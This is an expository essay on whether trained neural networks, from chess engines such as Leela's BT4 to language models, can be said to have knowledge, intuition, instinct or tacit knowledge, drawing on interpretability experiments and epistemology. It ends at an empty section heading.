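# Knowledge, intuition or instinct: how to describe what neural networks learn

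## What do the three words claim about a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. Such networks now answer questions, write code and play board games. People tend to describe them with words from human and animal psychology, saying that a network knows things, has intuitions or acts on instinct. Each of these words, when applied to a person or a bird, implies something about how the behaviour arose and what underlies it, and it is far from obvious which of these implications hold for a network.

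Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program that tries out continuations. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied one of Leela's networks, BT4, without the search. BT4 takes a position and computes a probability for each move in a single pass through fifteen layers, with no written reasoning. It reached an accuracy of 99.6% on puzzles with a checkmate in one move, and still reached 70.7% when the mate takes five moves.

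Suppose BT4 puts most of its probability on a queen sacrifice that forces mate three moves later. One onlooker says the network knows the winning move, another says it senses the move, and a third says it plays the move by instinct. They agree about the output, but "knows" adds that the move is right, and not just by luck. "Senses" suggests long experience and a judgement made without working through steps. "Instinct" suggests something built in that runs without foreseeing the mate.

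Lin and colleagues also describe a position that makes the choice harder. White can give mate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's own pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, the mating move rose to 91.7%. Something in the network was plainly sensitive to the mate in the original position, yet its top choice was a different move, so it is unclear whether the network knew about the mate.

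### How training produces the behaviour

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, set out the usual procedure for training a stack of such units. The weights start as small random numbers. In supervised learning the network receives an input, and a cost $L$ measures how far its output lies from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each weight $w$, how the cost would change if that weight changed a little, and the procedure moves the weight in the direction that lowers the cost:

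$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Nothing in the rule mentions chess, or language, or what any unit should come to stand for.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, applied this to chess. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that searches, label the positions. In one version the network learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move $a^*$ in position $s$, with the cost

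$$L = -\log P_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. If the network gives Stockfish's move a probability of 0.3, the cost is about 1.2; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Millions of small corrections of this sort leave behind a policy, a learned mapping from a situation to an action.

Their strongest policy estimated the winning chances of each legal move separately and played the best, which takes some thirty passes through the network for a typical position. The often-quoted rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess belongs to this version, so it is not a single-pass result. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler doubted that the policy was as strong as this rating suggests, and guessed at something nearer 2500 in over-the-board terms (*The Google Searchless chess engine*, 2024). The puzzle scores that Lin and colleagues published two years later do come from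 one pass per position.

The largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues can hardly have memorised its answers. It played the complete solution in 95.4% of the test puzzles, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. This matters for all three words, because nobody would say that a lookup table knows chess or has a feel for it.

Leela's networks learned their policy by reinforcement learning, with the engine playing against itself and the training signal coming from a reward rather than a labelled answer. *AlphaGomoku* (2018) describes this process in a similar program for five-in-a-row. The network's initial estimates guide a search through possible continuations, and the results of that search become training data for the network. A great deal of looking ahead therefore went into making such a policy, even if the user later switches the search off. Whether BT4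 looks ahead when it chooses a move is a separate question from how it learned to choose that move.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations, the temporary values that the network computes on the way to its output, change from one input to the next. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that brains do not divide learning from processing in this way. The division is easy to see in BT4, where Lin and colleagues found an activation pattern that marks the squares an enemy rook defends along its rank. In the mating position, the pattern was active on g7 and absent on h7, correctly, because the rook does not protect h7. They then intervened on the activations by copying the pattern onto h7, as though the rook did defend the pawn there, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Saying that the network knows this pawn is undefended therefore describes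 its activations and applies only while it processes that position, whereas saying that it knows how rooks defend describes its weights.

A language model's weights are trained in at least two stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This pushes it towards what people tend to write, true or false. In later training by reward, the model produces answers, and the kinds that people or automatic checks score highly become more probable. This pushes it towards whatever earned the reward, which is usually but not always close to what the trainers wanted. Both stages change the same weights, and a single answer does not show which stage is responsible for it.

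Besides its weights, a language model can use its context, the text in front of it while it answers. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from OpenAI, by giving it the full record of moves in each puzzle, and it solved 66.5%. The moves were in its context, and whatever it had learned about chess in general was in its weights. (That model is long out of date, and current ones often write out a chain of thought before they answer, which becomes part of their context.) The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues built received the current board and almost nothing about the moves that led to it. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs three times, but those networks could not tell whether a position had occurred before. More training would not have helped, because that information was specific to each game and was missing from the input. Conversely, when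 a model repeats a date from a document someone has just pasted in, its answer is no evidence of what its weights store.

### Five questions on which the words differ

**Where did the behaviour come from?** Biologists usually reserve "instinct" for behaviour that an animal doesn't have to learn, whereas psychologists usually trace intuition to recognition learned from experience. "Knowledge" implies less about where behaviour came from. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares a network's learned parameters to nurture and its architecture and learning rule to nature. By that division, nearly everything interesting about BT4 is nurture. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (Sun, 2024) uses "instinct" more broadly, for a relatively fixed pattern of response that involves no explicit reasoning. It accepts that people acquire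 some instincts through repetition, and concludes that language models correspond roughly to human intuition and instinct together. The paper predates the wide use of models that reason at length in text, so the comparison now best fits the answers that language models give immediately.

**Is its possessor aware of it?** "Aware" covers two things, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). He calls a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with being in pain or hearing a sound from the left. He calls a state access-conscious if a representation of its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He doesn't treat readiness for speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. "Phenomenal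 awareness" and "access awareness" refer to the same two things.

Block's main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter presses them to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Block does not count this as access, because the patient cannot reason from the information or act on it unprompted. He then imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself and announces that there is an X in his blind field. This patient has access to the visual information but still has no visual experience of it. Block's example of the opposite case, experience without access, is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's account, this person experienced the noise all along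 but gained access to it only at noon.

In the rook experiment, Lin and colleagues showed that information about the rook's coverage influences BT4's output. But information also influences a blindsight patient's guesses even though he lacks access to it in Block's sense, so evidence of influence is not enough to establish access. Phenomenal awareness is even harder to infer from behaviour. Block thinks a robot could conceivably perform all the same computations as a person and have no experience at all, though he grants that many philosophers reject the idea.

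**Does it involve foresight?** For a network, look-ahead means representing a future state and using it to choose the present action. Instinct does not require this, since an animal need not foresee what its behaviour is for. Intuition rules out conscious calculation, but it is less clear whether it also rules out unconscious calculation. It is also unsettled what chess networks do. Lin and colleagues report signs of look-ahead inside BT4, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in such a network.

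**Does it involve understanding?** *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network finding the only drawing move in a position and correctly evaluating the position as drawn. The position is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. A human who played the move could probably say why the fortress holds. Finding the move does not settle whether the network has any equivalent understanding. Sun defines intuition as understanding without explicit reason, but an account of intuition as trained recognition does not need to include understanding.

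**Must it be correct?** A person can know that something is true only if it is true. Know-how allows for mistakes, and even a good cook sometimes burns a sauce. Sadler played a 101-game match against Leela with its search cut down to a single position and scored 78%. He was amazed at how it steered through sharp openings without calculating, but he also kept expecting it to blunder. That record is compatible with skill, intuition or instinct, but each time the network blundered, it did not know the right move.

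The table lists the conditions usually required for using each word. "Disputed" marks the cells where competent writers disagree about the word itself or how to apply it to a machine.

| Question | Knowledge | Intuition | Instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Allows many sources; for facts, excludes a lucky guess | Usually requires learning from experience | Disputed: excludes learning in the usual biological sense, allows it in looser ones |
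| Awareness | Disputed: tacit knowledge allows its absence, stricter accounts require access | Disputed for networks: requires access to the judgement, excludes access to the steps behind it | Allows its presence or absence |
| Foresight | Allows its presence or absence | Disputed: excludes conscious look-ahead, may allow hidden look-ahead | Disputed: allows its absence, may exclude look-ahead towards the goal |
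| Understanding | Disputed: allows its absence for an isolated fact, less clearly for know-how | Disputed: required if intuition is a kind of understanding, optional if it is recognition | Allows its absence |
| Correctness | Required for propositional knowledge; know-how allows lapses | Allows error | Allows error |

The columns overlap, so evidence that one word applies is not automatically evidence against the others. A bird may know how to build a nest by instinct, and a doctor's hunch may also be knowledge if it is true and rests on enough good experience.

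### The engineers' looser usage

Engineers mostly use "knowledge" without any of this in mind. Storrs and Kriegeskorte write that a network's knowledge "is held by the weights". Lillicrap and Kording write that the weights of an image classifier "contain the knowledge" about many types of object, and *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) calls that knowledge "locked in the weights". Writers use "intuition" and "instinct" in a similar way. *AlphaGomoku* likens the network's first judgement to human intuition and the search to contemplation. *Learning to Play* (2026) matches the parts of a chess program to fast and slow human thinking. Antikythera's *Generality* puts "instinctive" in quotation marks when describing the learned shortcuts behind a language model's immediate replies.

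In this loose sense, weights contain knowledge if training has changed them so that the outputs carry information about the subject. This claim is often true and useful, but it is very weak. A network trained on wrong labels would store "knowledge" in the same way, and BT4 had knowledge of the mate on h7 even while it ranked another move higher.

The loose sense also doesn't imply that anyone could write the contents down. Lillicrap and Kording contrast noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play, with networks that recognise photographs. In 2019, engineers could not readily compress those networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. Researchers have since learned to pick out some of the contents, such as the rook pattern in BT4, though Lin and colleagues say that some of the patterns they extracted remain hard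 to interpret.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) places the difficulty between two older notions, explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A conventional question-answering program may have explicit knowledge in a strong sense, because it stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs match what the rule describes, whatever happens inside. Neural networks consult no such database, and conformity is too weak to distinguish between systems that produce the same answers in very different ways. Saying that the weights contain knowledge leaves open which internal structure, if any, produces the answers.

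## Can a network know something?

Philosophers usually require more for knowledge than engineers do when they use the word loosely. Suppose a user asks a language model where the landscape garden Koraku-en is, and the model correctly replies that it is in Okayama, in western Japan. Training has evidently left something in the weights that produces this answer. Whether the model knows where the garden is depends on what else knowledge requires.

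### Truth, belief and justification

The classical analysis concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. A person S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Nothing about networks prevents them from meeting the truth condition. The belief condition is harder. A belief is roughly a state of taking something to be true, which shapes what the believer says, does and infers. A language model can write "Koraku-en is in Okayama", as a believer would, but it also writes confident sentences when it continues a novel, so the sentence alone doesn't show that the model takes anything to be true. Justification is meant to rule out lucky guesses, and on the traditional view it consists of reasons the believer could give.

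In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job instead, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it.

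A similar case is easy to construct for a language model. A travel writer might mistake a small garden for Koraku-en and so write that it is in Okayama, where it happens to be. A model that learned the location from that page alone would answer correctly, and pages of that kind are usually right, but the model would be right only by coincidence.

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, changes the justification condition. A belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can cite reasons. This accommodates the many things people remember without remembering where they learned them, and it makes the condition easier for a network to meet. It doesn't resolve Gettier's cases, because a generally reliable process can still arrive at a truth by luck. Many reliabilists therefore add a condition to exclude such luck.

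### Information that guides action

Another approach starts from what knowledge is for. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) granted language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, and contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the idea in 2026, arguing that to know something is to possess information and use it to guide action. On this account, a guidebook knows nothing, because it contains information such as the location of Koraku-en but does not act on it.

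If using information were enough for knowledge, a thermostat would know the temperature. Paul therefore also requires flexible use of the information. Ants meet this requirement, because an ant that has wandered far from its nest in search of food can use information about its position to head home, even from places it has never been. Some other insects, of which the digger wasp is the standard example, don't meet it because they follow a fixed routine whatever the circumstances.

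Knowledge ordinarily involves belief, so for a model to know something, something in it must function as a belief. Paul calls this instrumental belief. The information must guide what the model does in a task, but the model doesn't need the rich picture of the world that a human belief is part of.

Paul's example is the garden Koraku-en. If a model has the garden's location and uses it in answering, it has instrumental knowledge of where the garden is. A fixed answer to one question would be poor evidence that the model can use this information flexibly. The evidence is stronger if the model also uses it to plan a rail itinerary, to correct a user who puts the garden in Kyoto, and to answer when someone asks in Japanese.

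Paul's contrast with human knowledge depends on the premise that language models lack world models, which is much less secure than her positive claim. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) complain that writers who deny world models often leave it unclear what one is. In a modest sense, a world model is internal structure that stands for facts about some domain and that the system uses. BT4's pattern for the squares an enemy rook defends is part of such a model. BT4 receives the whole board as input, so this doesn't settle anything about language models, but it shows that training on outputs alone can produce internal structure that stands for facts that aren't part of the training rule.

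In a more demanding sense, a world model represents what causes what, so that a system with one can work out what would happen if something were different. The evidence that language models have world models of this kind in general is weaker. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein try to refute the objection that language models do not represent the world, though they discuss representations more than dispositions to act. Yildirim and Paul themselves discussed how language models might recover some worldly knowledge, which makes having such knowledge a matter of degree.

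In the garden example, researchers could look for the structure by altering whatever in the activations encodes "Okayama" and checking whether the model's answers about the garden's prefecture, its nearest large station and its distance from Kyoto all change together. If only the direct answer changed, the model would have something closer to a stored phrase than to a map.

Cappelen and Dever would not let such a test decide the question. They argue that finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state, just as linguists ascribe hidden grammatical rules to speakers without having found a part of the brain that applies them. This is a fair point about proof, but their own case rests on evidence that falls short of proof, and by that standard an intervention is also some evidence. Paul's positive claim holds whether or not the premise is true, but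 if the premise is false, a language model knows more than she allows.

### Which cases measure reliability?

Reliabilism and Paul's account both require the model to be right for a dependable reason, but it is hard to say how dependable a model is. Suppose a model gives the correct location for 98 of 100 famous gardens but only 55 of 100 obscure ones.

| Class of cases (invented figures) | Right answers | Reliability |
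|---|---|---|
| Famous gardens | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Obscure gardens | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| All gardens on the list | 153 of 200 | 76.5% |
| Questions from users who ask about nine famous gardens for each obscure one | 937 of 1,000 | 93.7% |

Koraku-en is famous, so the model's answer about it belongs to three of these classes. One could also define the class as Japanese gardens, questions in English, or this one question, on which the model scores 100%. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing a class the generality problem. If the class is narrow enough, every true answer counts as perfectly reliable, including lucky guesses. If it is broad, mistakes about obscure gardens mean that the model doesn't know about Koraku-en. That seems wrong, since a Londoner can know where Hyde Park is even if she is usually wrong about parks in Leeds.

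A sensible way to choose is to ask which cases the model handles by the same process. Suppose it recalls the location for a share $r$ of the gardens, always correctly, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability $g$. Its score is then

$$r + (1-r)\,g$$

Let $g$ be 0.25, another invented figure. For obscure gardens, a score of 0.55 gives $r = 0.40$, so out of 100 locations the model recalls 40 and gets 15 more right from 60 guesses, which means more than a quarter of its right answers are lucky guesses. For famous gardens, a score of 0.98 gives an $r$ of about 0.97, and fewer than one right answer in 100 locations comes from a guess.

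On these assumptions, the network knows where a famous garden is in nearly every case where it answers correctly, and its poor record on obscure gardens doesn't count against this. It also knows where some obscure gardens are, although nobody could tell from a single correct answer whether it belonged to the 40 or the 15.

The score of 98% would not show this by itself. Someone who holds one of the fifty tickets in a fair lottery has a 98% chance of losing, but she doesn't know before the draw that she will lose, because nothing connects her belief to the result. For the model to know where the garden is, its answer has to result from the garden's location, by way of what people wrote about it. One way to check is to ask about Koishikawa Korakuen, a garden in Tokyo. A model with only a loose association between "Korakuen" and Okayama would tend to put that garden in Okayama too. Correct answers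 about both gardens, in several wordings, would be better evidence than a hundred correct answers to the original question.

### Knowing how

Many of the things networks do well don't involve stating facts. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that, and Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, applied a modified form of the distinction to neural networks. One of Ryle's examples is a witty person who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot give a recipe for either. Another is a boy learning chess, who at first recites the rules to himself and later follows them without thinking, perhaps even after he can no longer recite them. Whether such unstated rules count as tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense depends on the structure that produces the behaviour.

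Ryle also argued that know-how cannot always rest on propositions. If acting intelligently required consulting a proposition first, consulting it would itself be an act that one can do intelligently or stupidly. Doing it intelligently would require consulting another proposition, and so on without end.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is propositional. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They think the regress never starts, because someone can act on her knowledge that turning the knob opens a door without first consulting that knowledge. But a person can also watch a cyclist, correctly think "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off. They explain this by saying that a rider grasps the proposition in a practical way and the onlooker does not. Critics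 suspect that this practical way of grasping it is just the ability that Ryle was describing.

On Ryle's view, a chess network that plays consistently well has most of what it takes to know how to play chess. Stanley and Williamson would also require it to know that a certain way of proceeding is a way for it to win, which again raises the question of whether a network can have beliefs. Someone who accepts Paul's instrumental belief could perhaps argue that the network meets this requirement, since it has information about good moves and uses that information in choosing.

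Gillies sides with Ryle. He says that we find out whether someone can play the piano by asking her to play. He allows for lapses, as when the gymnast Simone Biles lost her bearings in the air at the Tokyo Olympics and could not do vaults she normally knew how to do. He then takes eight achievements of deep learning from a 2018 list, among them near-human image classification and superhuman Go, and argues that the corresponding human skills are all know-how. A network's skill may be opaque to us, but much human skill is opaque too. In the 1970s, engineers who wanted to program the rules behind experts' decisions asked the experts for those rules, but they often couldn't state them.

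Networks still differ from people in the mistakes they make, which weakens the comparison. Gillies reports that altering a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too slightly for a person to notice, led a trained network to classify it as a car. If a person made that mistake, we would doubt whether she knew how to recognise elephants at all. Gillies treats such errors as a reason to be careful about where we use networks. This seems right for know-how, since someone can know how to do something and still sometimes fail. Such errors also mean that a good average score is a poor guide to which failures to expect.

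He thinks networks generally do not provide knowledge with a rationale, meaning a result that some wider theory explains, corrects and supports with other kinds of evidence. He borrows an example from Leibniz. Every ancient people observed that day turns to night and back within twenty-four hours, but the rule fails near the poles. More observations from the Mediterranean would not have revealed the exception, whereas astronomy predicts it. Causal claims work similarly. Rain follows a falling barometer often enough for the barometer to be useful, but tampering with it doesn't cause rain, and no number of readings would make up for not understanding why.

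A network's learned function is too complicated for people to fit into a theory in this way, so Gillies concludes that it gives know-how without a rationale. He makes an exception for what people can learn from the training data, using the philosopher Emily Sullivan's discussion of Deep Patient, a network that predicted illnesses from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had been tested did little to help predict the disease. This suggests that the network's predictions partly depended on doctors' decisions to order tests, which people could work out without decoding its weights.

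A result that became known in July 2026 complicates his conclusion. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be inverted. Its finders had used the AI model Fable. Anyone with the right training can confirm the counterexample by a short calculation. Yet the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, as presented, the construction looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own explanation of it as an exercise. The result therefore came with conclusive grounds for believing it but very little explanation of why such a counterexample should exist. Gillies's "rationale" covers both, and a network can evidently help to supply the grounds without the explanation. He is also mainly concerned with what people get from a network, which is a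 separate matter from whether the network itself has any grasp of the reasons.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

In 1985, the epistemologist Ernest Sosa distinguished two grades of knowledge, animal and reflective. Someone has animal knowledge if her beliefs respond directly to the facts, for instance through perception or memory, with little or no reflection. She has reflective knowledge if she also understands how the fact fits into a wider whole that includes her own belief and how she came by it. The philosopher Jun Otsuka, whom Gillies quotes, thinks it is hard to deny that deep learning models have some animal knowledge, but finds it unclear whether they have or will acquire reflective knowledge.

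Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, draws a similar distinction but sets a stricter standard for knowledge. He accepts that language models come close to reliabilist justification but holds that only reflective justification produces knowledge. A rational agent either understands the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, assesses how reliable its sources are. In his view, language models do neither; they pass on information whose basis other people have already established.

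This describes the Koraku-en answer well. People visited the garden in Okayama and wrote about it, and the model conveys what they wrote. The description doesn't fit the Jacobian counterexample well, because nobody had established that result in advance. Hila could reply that the mathematicians who checked it supplied the reflective justification, and he may be right in this case. But he would then have to give up his claim that the models only transmit established information, even if he could keep his claim about reflection.

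The rest of the disagreement between Hila and Otsuka is partly about the word "knowledge". Otsuka uses "animal knowledge" for what Hila calls "reliable information", and neither thinks that a model's reliability makes it reflective. If knowledge requires reflective justification, as in Hila's usage, it is hard to see how a dog can know where its food bowl is. Cappelen and Dever raise this question for anyone who makes knowledge very sophisticated.

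Chuma and colleagues apply the grades to whole communities. They argue that results passed only among machines reach at most the animal grade, because the reflective grade requires intellectual virtues that people cannot hand over to technology. They fairly describe this argument as interpretive conjecture. It relies on a premise about what machines can never do, and one refuted conjecture and one explanation written by a human are too little evidence for that premise.

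### The strongest yes

Cappelen and Dever go further than Paul or Otsuka. They start from what they regard as plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France, and answers correctly. They then reason from connections that we rely on in dealing with one another. If something reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly, it knows about that subject, and whatever has knowledge also has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions bring goals. They conclude that language models are full cognitive agents that know, believe, desire and plan, a view they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

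They insist that this is an argument from evidence. Correct answers are strong evidence that a system has knowledge but don't make it have knowledge, just as standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that someone is a murderer but doesn't make them one. They can therefore admit that a system might conceivably give all the right answers and have no mental states, since the mere possibility doesn't weaken the evidence.

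Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that the language model Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They find this position unstable. Teachers set tests because correct answers indicate knowledge, they argue, and if Claude's answer doesn't indicate knowledge, its continuing success looks like a fluke. But Adam has a better reply than they allow, which is that training made the model a reliable source, as Hila says, and that this explains its success without attributing beliefs to it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which criticises the two philosophers for leaving some questions unexplored, gives an example that supports this reply. When a doctor accidentally says something she didn't mean, her words have a meaning that doesn't match what she had in mind, so a meaningful answer does not by itself reveal a belief.

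The evidence also gets weaker along the chain. Cappelen and Dever list seven connections. If each held for language models with a probability of 0.9 (again an invented figure), independently of the others, the two steps from answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief would both hold with a probability of 0.81, but all seven would hold with a probability of only about 0.48. The connections are surely not independent, but later conclusions still depend on more of them, so one can accept what Cappelen and Dever say about knowledge and remain unconvinced about desires.

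In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have knowledge. A map does not know the way home, they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They argue that models are also tools, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. A language model has no tasks of its own, only ours, and strictly speaking it doesn't do anything. If they are right, a model has no actions for information to guide, and it isn't the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

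Paul's account provides an answer to the comparison with a map. A person has to read a map and choose the road, whereas a language model with access to a booking site can itself use a stored location to book a train ticket to Okayama. The fact that the tasks are ours doesn't show that the model isn't acting, since a sheepdog also works on the shepherd's tasks. Goddu and colleagues would presumably reply that the dog has needs and a life of its own. This is a real disagreement, because they think that only a living thing with something at stake can know anything, while neither Paul's conditions nor the classical ones include that requirement.

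Goddu and colleagues' other argument is that no amount of prediction amounts to understanding how to make something happen. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them. They reserve the term "instrumental knowledge" for what animals learn from the consequences of their own actions. This is a good objection to treating success at prediction as causal understanding. It has less force against current language models as a whole, because training by reward changes a model's weights according to the consequences of its own answers. This at least distantly resembles the learning that Goddu and colleagues have in mind, although the consequences are mostly scores rather than events in the world the answers describe.

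Other opponents accept that a language model has beliefs but deny that they are justified. They argue that a model has no senses and therefore lacks the evidence that knowledge requires. Cappelen and Dever first consider the reply that the training documents told the model that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. They reject it as too simple, because the model understood no English at the start of training, and one cannot tell something to a listener who doesn't understand. They suggest instead that the model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is a kind of evidence for that continuation. English speakers rely on similar evidence when a string of words strikes them as ungrammatical. They acquired that feeling through long exposure to the language, and it counts as evidence even though they usually can't state the rule behind it.

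The analogy has a weak point. English grammar depends on how English speakers are inclined to talk, so a speaker's trained inclinations are bound to be a good guide to it, but the capital of Mongolia does not depend on how anyone is inclined to talk. If most of the documents had been wrong about the capital, the model would have had the same sort of inclination towards a false answer. Cappelen and Dever admit that differences between the two kinds of training might matter, and this one does. The invented model's inclination to say "Okayama" is evidence about Koraku-en only to the extent that such inclinations are reliable. They are correct very often for famous gardens and not much more than half the time for obscure ones.

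## Can a network have tacit knowledge?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much of human knowledge is like a speaker's feel for grammar. In 1966 he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was face recognition. As Chuma and colleagues recount, we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. A witness can show the police what a face looked like by choosing from an Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but she still can't describe how she matches the drawings to the face she remembers.

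The remark alone doesn't show that a network has tacit knowledge. BT4 can't explain how it finds a mating move, but a thermostat can't explain what it does either, and nobody concludes that the thermostat has hidden knowledge. We need a positive reason to think that the network uses a particular rule or fact.

The linguist Noam Chomsky faced this problem when he explained people's speech by grammatical rules that they follow but cannot state. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that different sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says equally well. If she can't state any of them, what makes one set the rules she actually follows? The philosopher Céline Budding describes a version of the problem for networks in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may fit two rules equally well. One is that cats have pointed ears and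 dogs have floppy ones, and the other is that cats have slitted pupils and dogs have round ones. The network's answer for a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would rule out one of them, but it wouldn't show what inside the network produces the answer.

Gareth Evans answered Quine by imagining a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another has learned the twenty words and a rule for combining them. They say and understand the same things. But if an injury destroyed a small part of what each has learned, the first speaker might lose a single sentence, while the second might lose all ten sentences that contain a certain word. The two descriptions therefore differ about what depends on what inside the speaker, and we can test them even if neither speaker can state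 a rule.

### Davies's three constraints

In 1990 Martin Davies used this idea to define tacit knowledge for neural networks. A network can meet his definition without storing a sentence as a database would, but producing outputs that happen to match a rule is not enough. The definition has three constraints, which Budding illustrates with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

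Davies's first constraint, which he calls semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about cities do. The meanings of these sentences also determine which inputs belong together, because every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location depends on the same fact, whatever its wording.

The main constraint, causal systematicity, is that where several input-output pairs share such a pattern, a single component inside the network must help to cause all of them. The toy network would meet this constraint if one component led from every Eiffel Tower prompt to "Paris" and another led from every Brandenburg Gate prompt to "Berlin", but not if it had memorised a separate link for each prompt.

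The remaining constraint, syntactic structure, is that prompts about the Eiffel Tower must share some physical property, not a grammatical one, that makes the network process them through the same component. This could be a pattern of activity at the input. Without it, it would be an accident if the same component processed them all.

A researcher can tell the two versions of the toy network apart with an intervention. Suppose the researcher changes the component behind the first prompt in the table so that it produces "Berlin".

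| Prompt | Normal answer | After changing a shared Eiffel Tower component | After changing one memorised link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to the city of | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré-Cœur is in | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The last row matters as much as the second because if the network's answers also placed the Sacré-Cœur in Berlin, the researcher would have changed something broader than a fact about one tower.

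Rewording the prompts would often be enough to show, without any intervention, that a network had only memorised its answers. But a network could have one mechanism for prompts that begin with the tower and a separate one for prompts that end with it. It could then answer both kinds correctly however they were worded, and only an intervention would reveal that it had learned the fact twice.

### Davies's objection and Budding's reply

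Davies denied that networks of the usual kind have tacit knowledge, because he thought they fail the constraint of syntactic structure. They spread each representation over many units, and the pattern changes with the context, as the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had emphasised. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the coffee inputs have no property in common, nothing makes the network process them through the same component.

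Many of the people who built such networks would have agreed. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents their standard view, on which a grammar describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't come from explicit or tacit knowledge of the grammar. The paper also discusses a "rogue" alternative, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the grammar. Davies's verdict is awkward, though, because it puts a network that copes with new sentences in the same class as a lookup table.

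Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strict. Language models first turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She proposes that this similarity is enough, because a network that represents related inputs close together can recognise them as related and process them in the same way, even though they have no identical part.

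The reply is partly right, but closeness guarantees less than she needs. The altered photograph of an elephant that a network took for a car was extremely close to the original, yet the network treated the two differently. "Paris" and "Berlin" also have similar embeddings, since both are capital cities, but the toy network has to distinguish them.

However, her weaker constraint isn't needed for some prompts. The first layer of a language model looks up the same embedding for a piece of text wherever it occurs, and the surrounding words change its representation only in later layers. So all prompts that contain the words "Eiffel Tower" share an identical property at the input. The harder cases are prompts that refer to the tower without naming it, such as a question about the iron tower at the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. Only experiments can settle whether the network processes all of these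 prompts through one component.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

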